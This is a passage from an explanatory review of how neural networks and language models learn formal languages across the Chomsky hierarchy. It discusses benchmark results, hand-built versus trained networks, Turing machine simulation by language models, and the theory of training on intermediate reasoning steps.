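Delétang and colleagues reported the best run because they wanted to know whether a type of network can learn the right method at all. That is reasonable, since one success is enough to answer the question. But the best run is little evidence of how reliably training succeeds. When scores are averaged over the random starting points, the Tape-RNN reaches 90% on six tasks instead of eleven, and the transformer's score on sorting falls from 91.9% to 35.7%.

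Some networks were also run more times than others. The Tape-RNN's score on each task is the best of 180 runs, because the researchers tried different numbers of tapes and extra steps, while the RNN's is the best of 30. The extra runs probably don't explain the gap on duplication, where the RNN's runs all scored close to 50%. The Tape-RNN's jumps, which an ordinary linear bounded automaton lacks, are a more serious advantage there, because the distance from a symbol to its copy in a doubled string is exactly one jump.

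Delétang and colleagues trained the transformer 150 times per task, using five ways of encoding each symbol's position in the string. None of the five gave good results on most tasks. They suspect that the position information itself causes problems, since positions beyond 40 produce values that did not occur in training. In the reversal task, activity in the transformer's first layer looked much the same for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. Butoi and colleagues mention later work in which randomised positions improved the transformer's results on the same tasks, so part of the failure seems to come from the encoding rather than the transformer itself.

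Changing how the transformer generates its output has an even larger effect. In the main experiment, it generated all the output symbols at once. In a second experiment, it generated them one at a time, with access to the symbols it had already generated. Its best score rose from 52.8% to 100% on duplicating a string, but fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on sorting. The tasks and their levels were the same in both experiments, so it is hard to place "the transformer" in the hierarchy based on these scores.

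Delétang and colleagues also suggest that the hierarchy sets a hard limit on what larger networks and more data can achieve. They trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for up to ten million steps, and the scores on most tasks stayed low. But one result counts against reading this as a limit on what transformers can represent. The transformer scored 90% or more with five layers at checking whether the first and last symbols are equal, but only 50.1% with 20 layers, no better than guessing. The extra layers could in principle pass the earlier result along almost unchanged, so the failure here was in training. The researchers also say that a failure in their experiments doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist.

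### Tasks at the same level that need different things

The seven context-sensitive tasks have little in common beyond their level. Sorting a string made up of five different symbols takes only five counters, so an LSTM can do it almost perfectly even though it fails to reverse a string, which is a task one level lower. The Stack-RNN reached 78.1% on sorting by blending its push and "leave alone" actions in a way that imitates counters.

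The networks may fail at binary multiplication because they have too little time, which the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't measure. The usual method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input's length, but the networks get only a few steps per symbol.

The level of addition depends on how the two numbers are presented. Delétang and colleagues class it as context-sensitive because their networks read one number in full before the other. If a network reads both numbers together, digit by digit from the right, it only has to store whether to carry a 1, so a finite transducer is enough.

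A network with a nondeterministic stack broke the pattern by scoring 100% on a context-sensitive task, in which one symbol of a doubled string is hidden and the network has to name it. The ordinary Stack-RNN scored only 55.2%. The network with the nondeterministic stack still scored 100% when the researchers reduced its stack to a single cell. They conjecture that it stored the information it needed in the blended values in that cell. A memory made of real numbers differs from the stack in the theory, so a network may use it in ways that a pushdown automaton cannot.

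### Training networks as recognisers

Butoi and colleagues object that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies recognisers, while most of these experiments trained networks to turn one string into another. If they are right, the results are evidence about a similar hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Their benchmark, FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), has 18 languages, many based on the earlier tasks. For example, the reversal task becomes a language in which each string is a binary sequence, then a marker, then the same sequence reversed.

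Random strings outside the language are usually too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues made half of their negative examples by taking a string in the language and inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols. For each language, they trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 weights.

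Butoi and colleagues also ran every experiment twice, with different validation sets. The network doesn't train on the strings in a validation set, but its performance on them determines when training stops and which version of the network to keep. In the first regime, these strings had at most 40 symbols, so the data didn't favour any particular way of generalising to longer strings. They use this regime to measure inductive bias. In the second, the strings had up to 80 symbols, which helps to select networks that generalise. They call the best score in this regime "expressivity", but it still depends on training and doesn't measure what the network could do with other weights.

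Even with the longer validation strings and the best of 40 runs, the networks solved only regular languages and Majority, the language of binary strings with more 1s than 0s. Majority is context-free, but a single counter is enough to recognize it. The RNN was perfect on six of the seven regular languages. The transformer was perfect on two of the seven and just short of perfect on Majority.

Some of the failures had high scores. The RNN and the LSTM both scored 95% on strings followed by a marker and their mirror image, but a recogniser could do as well without comparing the two halves. If it only checks that there is exactly one marker with equally many symbols on each side, it accepts every string in the language and rejects nearly all random strings. If each edited string has exactly one edit, it also rejects all of those except the ones where a 0 was changed to a 1 or the reverse. These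 are about a sixth of the edited strings, so it scores about 96%. The networks may not have worked this way, but it fits what Butoi and colleagues found for binary addition, where the RNN and the LSTM erred only by accepting strings with the right format and the wrong sum.

### Where the two studies disagree

The table compares the two studies on three regular tasks. Each cell gives the percentage scores of the transformer, the RNN and the LSTM, in that order. Guessing scores about 50%, except on the cycle task in the first column, where it scores 20%.

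| Task | Delétang and colleagues, average run | Butoi and colleagues, average run, short validation strings | Butoi and colleagues, best run, long validation strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last symbols equal | 67.7 / 100 / 100 | 99 / 60 / 83 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 50.4 / 95.5 / 100 | 56 / 71 / 90 | 60 / 100 / 100 |
| Position on a cycle of five | 33.9 / 100 / 90.0 | 84 / 93 / 90 | 93 / 93 / 93 |

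Transformers fail on parity in both studies, as expected from the theory of sensitivity. On the first task, the two studies rank the networks in opposite orders. The difference between recognition and transduction can't explain this, because the earlier version of the task also has a one-symbol answer, "yes" or "no". The set-ups differ in many other ways. For example, Delétang and colleagues used a one-layer RNN and up to 128 million fresh strings, while Butoi and colleagues used five layers and repeated the same 10,000 strings.

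On the cycle task, switching from computing the answer to recognising correct strings probably matters. A transducer reads the moves and outputs the final position, while a recogniser reads the moves followed by a digit and has to check that the digit is right. Butoi and colleagues found that all three kinds of network wrongly accepted strings with the right format and the wrong digit. Larger networks, more data and more negative examples of this kind didn't help. Although a finite automaton can do both tasks, a network that learns to compute a function may not be able to learn to recognise the corresponding language.

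Butoi and colleagues did not test networks with a stack or a tape, so their study doesn't test the finding that such memories help with higher levels of the hierarchy. They cite experiments by DuSell and Chiang in which networks with stacks did better than LSTMs and transformers at predicting strings followed by their mirror images, with and without a marker between the two.

### Languages below the regular level

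The regular languages have levels of their own. One level is the star-free languages, which can be described using "or", "not" and concatenation but without repetition. Roughly, an automaton for a star-free language never has to count in cycles, whereas an automaton for parity does. Researchers have linked this class closely to transformers, so whether a language is star-free might be a better predictor of whether transformers learn it than its level in the Chomsky hierarchy.

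In Butoi and colleagues' results, the transformer failed on all three regular languages that require counting in cycles: parity, the cycle of five positions and arithmetic modulo 5. It solved two of the four star-free languages, one that depends only on the first symbol and one that depends only on the first and last symbols. On the other two, it reached only 86% accuracy for the strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, and 82% for balanced brackets of two types nested at most three deep.

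The transformer's failure on repeated 01 is striking because this language is about as simple as an infinite language can be. Apart from the empty string, it contains exactly the strings that start with 0, end with 1 and never have two equal symbols next to each other. A recogniser can check this by looking at neighbouring pairs. The transformer made most of its mistakes on strings one or two edits away from a correct one, so it tended to overlook a single fault in a long string. Earlier researchers had already constructed a transformer that recognises the nested brackets, so suitable weights exist, but training didn't reach them.

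Regular languages also make the experiments easier to design. The complement of a regular language is regular too, so an automaton can directly generate strings outside the language. Van der Poel and colleagues generate the negative examples this way in MLRegTest, a benchmark that covers only regular languages. Butoi and colleagues point out that this method isn't available for many higher classes, so they edit strings instead.

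### Networks selected for short descriptions

Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that their length cut-off technically makes all their languages finite, and that they can't claim the networks succeed at every length without extracting the automata inside them. If a network is small enough, though, a person can read it and prove what it does.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks to minimise description length. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so that a simple weight such as 2/5 takes 13 bits and a more exact one such as 387/1000 takes 41. Gradient training can't minimise description length, because it jumps when a weight changes slightly, so they used a genetic algorithm. For 25,000 generations, the algorithm copied the better networks in a population of 125,000, randomly changed the copies' weights, units and connections,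 and used them to replace networks with longer total descriptions.

From 100 examples of aⁿbⁿ with n up to 14, this search found a network that was right on about a thousand longer strings. With 500 examples, it also succeeded on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, on balanced brackets of one type and on strings of a's, b's and c's in which the number of c's is the sum of the other two. The network for aⁿbⁿ uses one unit as a counter and predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. Lan and colleagues worked out the value of every unit at every stage and so proved that the network predicts correctly for all n, with probabilities off by less than one in a million. (This assumes exact arithmetic.)

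The best of 84 ordinary recurrent network configurations, trained for comparison, scored 99.8% on aⁿbⁿ, but a network that goes on predicting b forever would get the same score. The score counts only symbols that the earlier part of the string determines, so such a network makes one mistake per string, at the end, and the strings average more than 500 b's each.

The search failed on balanced brackets of two types, which need a stack. Lan and colleagues had built a correct network for this language by hand, with 23 units and the whole stack stored in one number. Its total description took 147,804 bits, while the best network the search found took 148,497, so the search missed a correct network that was also better by the chosen measure. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes this failure to the limits of the search. One possible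 reason is that a counter can improve step by step, while a stack may bring no benefit until all its parts are in place.

### A correct LSTM that training does not reach

Building a correct network by hand can also show why gradient training misses it. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM that handles aⁿbⁿ for every n, then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. They trained the best network on strings up to n = 21 and selected it using strings up to n = 71. It had developed an inexact counter, which worked up to n = 72 but began to accept strings with one b too few at n = 73.

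Both networks have an average loss of 0.358 on the training data, so the usual measure of error hardly distinguishes them. Another network, trained for longer, reached 0.357 but was worse on long strings. Long strings are so rare in the data that getting them right barely lowers the loss, and a network can lower it a little by fitting chance variations in how often short strings appear.

Researchers often add a penalty for large weights to encourage simple solutions. Here that makes things worse, because the hand-built network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its counter from leaking. With one common penalty, the hand-built network's total loss is 250, compared with 16.7 for the trained network. When Lan and colleagues measured description length instead, the hand-built network had the shorter description, at about 3,920 bits compared with 5,880 for the trained one. Description length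 was also the only measure they tried by which no neighbouring network scored better than the hand-built one.

They conclude that training misses the correct network because of the objective it minimises, not because of bad luck or too few attempts. The evidence is good but incomplete, because they could examine only small regions around the two networks, and a correct network with small weights might exist elsewhere. Switching the objective to description length also doesn't provide a way to search for the correct network, since gradient training can't minimise description length directly.

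### Separating a task's difficulty from its frequency

Experiments on formal languages can also mislead because the data for different tasks differ in more than one way. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on a mixture of an easy language and parity, and compared two ways of measuring how much data a task needs. The usual way is to generate many sets of examples, count how often the task occurs in each, and see how the error varies with the count. The other is to set the count while leaving everything else about the source unchanged.

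Generating data until the count happens to be right would take far too long. For each state of the automaton that produces the strings, the method calculates the probability that the rest of the string will contain exactly 0, 1, 2 or more occurrences of the chosen event. It divides the required total among the strings, then uses these probabilities to build each string symbol by symbol so that it contains its share of the occurrences.

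The two approaches gave different answers, and in one experiment opposite ones. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues generated 952 random 50-state automata and measured how well networks learned a particular symbol. When the researchers set the number of occurrences themselves, the error fell as the number increased. In the ordinary data, the error rose until the symbol occurred about 250 times, then fell. Automata that rarely produce the symbol on their own are also easier to learn, so the ordinary comparison mixes this effect with that of having more examples. The team trained each kind of network at only one size and doesn't present the results as general conclusions about LSTMs or transformers.

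Comparisons between levels of the Chomsky hierarchy are hard to interpret because tasks from different levels usually also differ in output length, the number of possible answers and the distance between relevant symbols. Duplicating a string, for example, takes twice as much output as reversing it. A fairer comparison is between reversing a string and another of Delétang and colleagues' tasks, in which the network writes the symbols from the odd positions first and then those from the even positions. Both tasks rearrange the symbols of any binary string, so the outputs are equally long, but a stack gives the right order only for reversal. The Stack-RNN's best score was 100% on reversal and 51.9% on the other task, while the Tape-RNN reached 100% on both.

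## Language models and training on intermediate steps

The networks in those experiments started from random weights, and most learned one small task each. A large language model is tested after training on an enormous amount of text, including textbooks on automata. It can take a description of a machine in words and write out intermediate steps before it answers. Tests of these models therefore often put the complete machine in the prompt and check whether the model can run it, which is a different skill from inferring a hidden machine.

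### A benchmark with tasks from all four levels

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) presents ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks: 24 regular, 44 context-free, 27 context-sensitive and 20 recursively enumerable. In one task, the prompt lists the transitions of a linear bounded automaton for palindromes. The model has to simulate it on the string abba and give the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks left on the tape. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

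The team tested twelve models from around mid-2025, with one attempt per task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
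| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 10 |
| Average of all twelve | 22 | 13 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

On average, the models tested by Dong and colleagues did best on the regular tasks, but scores did not fall steadily above that level. GPT-5 scored three times as high on the recursively enumerable tasks as on the deterministic context-free ones, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular ones. There are also so few tasks per level that a single task moves a score by more than three points. The scores therefore support a weaker claim than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the hierarchy strictly orders the models' performance, with a sharp drop between the context-free and context-sensitive levels.

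Input length had a clearer effect, with accuracy falling sharply on longer inputs even for the simpler classes of language. This makes sense because each task is one finite run, and a long run of a finite automaton can take more steps than a short run of a Turing machine.

Extra computation helped only modestly. When DeepSeek V3.1 reasoned at greater length, its average rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, with a large gain on regular tasks and a loss on context-sensitive ones. A majority vote over 32 attempts reached 17.4%. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer whenever any of the 32 attempts produced one, the score was 39.1%. Each doubling of the attempts added about five points, so the team estimates that reaching 90% would take over 10,000 attempts. This estimate assumes that a trend measured over five doublings continues for about ten more. Reaching 90% this way would also require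 a checker, and on most of these tasks a program that can check the answer could compute it directly.

### Small errors in long runs

A newer test isolates the effect of length. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) generated 116 random Turing machines that have two to eight states and halt after 8 to 128 transitions. The prompt breaks each transition into seven small steps, such as finding the current state and looking up the matching rule. The model carries out one transition at a time, and the run ends at its first mistake.

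Lima and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 transitions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 transitions onward. Accuracy here is the share of runs with no mistake so far, so Lima and colleagues are too harsh when they interpret this result as getting a transition right only a quarter of the time. A model that got 97.7% of its transitions right would complete 60 transitions without a mistake in about a quarter of its runs, because 0.977⁶⁰ is about 0.25. At 99.9% per transition, 94% of runs would be error-free at that point. A modest gain in reliability at each transition therefore greatly extends the runs a model can complete.

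The models generally did better when the prompt included the whole conversation so far, although the current tape and the rules contain everything they need. Lima and colleagues suggest that the earlier worked steps serve as a guide. All four models ran on their default settings, which lead some to write much more working per transition than others, so the ranking may not reflect each model's best performance.

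None of these was among the strongest models of late 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) includes two newer ones, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but its task is to write code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. Scores fell as the number of stages grew. In some set-ups, they had dropped to about a fifth of their starting level by 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra lost the least when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool.

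The decline also varies a great deal between models. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compared procedures of 5 and 95 steps. The share of answers that showed exactly the required number of steps fell by 57 percentage points for one model and by less than 3 for another. (Showing the right number of steps is a low bar, since only 37% of those answers had every step correct.)

Language models can also complete long procedures. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one language model directed a complete MD5 computation through a long chain of requests. MD5 is a standard method for turning a file into a short fingerprint, and each step depends on the one before, so lucky guesses don't help. In the strictest version, a second language model did all the arithmetic, and ordinary software only checked the values afterwards. This shows that language models don't inevitably lose track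 in long computations, though we can't infer from one successful arrangement how often others succeed.

### The same task with and without the steps

These tests use models that are already trained. Other experiments train two models with the same architecture on the same task, one on questions and answers alone and the other with the intermediate steps included.

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) compared transformers trained on worked solutions with transformers trained on answers alone, using several tasks that included arithmetic and equations. Three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, while transformers with three to five layers typically failed when trained on answers alone. Accuracy with worked solutions stayed above 95% even when 30% of the training solutions had a missing step and a wrong symbol.

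The gap is even wider for a version of parity in which only k of the bits count and the learner has to discover which ones. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on strings of 100 bits. The transformer learned the task for k between 20 and 100 when the training data included the intermediate steps, but without them it failed to learn the task at k = 4 within the allowed number of examples.

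That failure occurs even though the examples contain enough information to identify the four bits. There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four bits out of 100, and each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 30 examples almost certainly leave only the right one. A computer can find it quickly by solving a system of equations. The transformer could also represent the answer by attending to the four positions and checking whether their sum is even. But a guess with three of the four positions right agrees with the correct answers only half the time, like any other wrong guess, so gradient training gets almost no sign that the guess is close. When training includes the intermediate steps, the learner can look for one bit at a time, with only 100 candidates for each.

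Seeing intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose two automata give different answers on one string in 1,000 but pass through different states on half of all strings. A learner that sees only answers needs about 1,000 random examples on average to tell them apart, while one that also sees the states needs about two. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measure this effect in *CoT Information*. For each hypothesis with an error rate above ε, they compute −log of the probability that it matches the target in both steps and answer on a random input. The lowest of these values replaces ε in the usual estimate of the data needed, which is proportional to 1/ε.

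For a small random automaton and strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that examples with states would be worth about 600 times as much as examples with answers alone. Simulated learners, which picked at random among the automata that fit their data, needed between 100 and 1,000 times fewer examples when the states were included. The gain was only about fivefold for a second task, in which a simple rule computes 16 bits in sequence, each from the eight bits before it. In that task, any rule that ever gives a different answer from the target rule does so on at least about 5% of inputs, so a learner can eliminate wrong rules fairly quickly from answers alone.

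### How the number of examples grows with the number of steps

Theorists have since asked how this advantage changes as the number of intermediate steps grows. According to *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, Eran Malach proved in 2024 that a simple linear next-token predictor can learn any computable function on binary inputs of a fixed length if it trains on the intermediate steps. Malach's analysis used a separate function for each step. Later work, starting with Joshi and colleagues in 2025, uses a single unknown function that produces all T tokens in sequence, with the last token as the answer.

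If a learner sees only the answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that almost any slower rate of growth also occurs for some class of functions. If the learner sees all the steps, the number of examples doesn't depend on T, provided the class is simple enough to learn from single tokens.

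In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) found a simple algorithm that needs as few examples as possible when there are only two tokens. It trains several predictors on random resamples of the data, each of which must reproduce every worked solution in its sample, and takes a majority vote at each token. Every predictor may make a mistake somewhere in a long solution, but most of them are usually right at any given step. For 95% confidence, the vote needs 16 predictors for solutions of 1,000 steps and 26 for solutions of a million steps.

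In these theorems, each whole solution counts as one example, so the amount of text still grows with T. They also assume that the learner can find a predictor that fits all the data, which may take too much computation.

### Training on short procedures and running long ones

The form of the steps affects how well a model handles longer inputs. In *The Imitation Game*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on solutions that imitate a Turing machine. A program wrote out every operation in order, kept each one small and copied the values each operation needs next to where the model would use them. The study covered 18 tasks, most with 100,000 training examples.

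For addition, the model trained on numbers of 10 to 30 digits, some with decimal points. Its accuracy was 97% at those lengths, 92.5% on 31 to 40 digits and 86.5% on 41 to 50. With two earlier ways of formatting the sums, accuracy on the longest numbers was 24% and 35%. Leaving out any one of the three features usually reduced accuracy on longer inputs, in one task from 92% to 21%. Wording the solutions more like human reasoning made little difference. Training on one task barely helped with others that use the same kind of algorithm.

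In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this limit by teaching a model to run any program. They trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute single steps of MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation. The training programs took at most 128 lines of working. On new programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles, the model made no mistakes in about 225,000 steps. The longest run took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training maximum.

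Software outside the model helps make such long runs possible by deleting the working whenever a sub-calculation ends and keeping only the result. The model therefore never had to read more than about 2,200 tokens at once in these tests. It acts as a finite control that can look things up, and the text around it serves as the memory, as with the finite device with pencil and paper. The tests give strong evidence that the model generalises to larger numbers of steps, but they don't show that it can handle programs whose current state is too large for its 4,096-token window. Training also took a large amount of data, roughly 490 billion tokens.

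### Writing a program instead of running it

Many of these limits disappear if the model writes a program and a computer runs it. Lima and colleagues' software includes a Python program that follows the same method as their prompt and can run any of the 116 machines to the end. The best language model cost an average of $1.71 per run and had made a mistake in most runs by the 60th transition. The programs for the ChomskyBench tasks gave perfect answers in under a millisecond, while the models took from ten seconds to six minutes and were usually wrong.

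People wrote those programs, so the comparison shows the benefit of running a program, not how reliably a model can write one. Even so, a model's score for simulating a machine token by token is a poor guide to what it can do with a computer, because it then only has to describe the machine correctly, as the small device did when it printed a Turing machine's program. But running the code doesn't help the model choose the right rule, and a program for the wrong language will give wrong answers even if it runs correctly.

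### Inferring a machine from the prompt

Testing that choice would require a prompt that hides the machine and shows only some of its inputs and outputs. None of the scores above measure this. Because the record would be finite, the model's guess would depend on its bias, which comes from its training.

Xu and colleagues describe work by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), who trained networks to approximate a universal predictor like Solomonoff's. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained the networks to predict the next output symbol from the symbols printed so far, without access to the program or the machine's state. Any such network is computable, so by Putnam's argument it fails to predict some computable sequence, though that sequence may never come up in practice.

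A model that can choose inputs and run code could also implement L* and use it to query the black box. It would then have the guarantees of L*, but it would also need equivalence queries or a known limit on the number of states.

### Rewards for the final answer

Some training methods still give the model only inputs and outputs. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model receives a question, writes its own working without being shown any correct steps, and gives an answer. An automatic checker compares the answer with the correct one, and training makes the working more likely if the answer was right. The reward depends only on the model's answer and the correct one, so it can't contain more information about the target than the correct answers do. Hanneke and colleagues' results for learning from answers alone therefore apply to a learner that starts with no other knowledge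 of the target.

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already trained on many worked solutions, and reinforcement learning can build on them. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the problem in about one attempt out of eight, which gives the training correct solutions to reinforce. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

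If the answer is "yes" or "no", half of all random guesses are rewarded, and training also reinforces the faulty steps that came with them. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) compares several ways of training a transformer that generates its own intermediate values, using 100,000 strings of 64 bits. One measures only the error in the final answer. Others also measure the error in the intermediate values, which lets the transformer learn parity efficiently.

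Intermediate steps that a model learns to write through reinforcement learning may also be less useful as training data. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and compared this with fine-tuning on the same number of solutions written by a program. On the one task they tested this way, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 72% at the training lengths and 62% on the longest inputs, while the model trained on the program's solutions scored 98% and 90%. They found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to try many approaches and skip steps, which can be enough to reach the right answer on a short problem.
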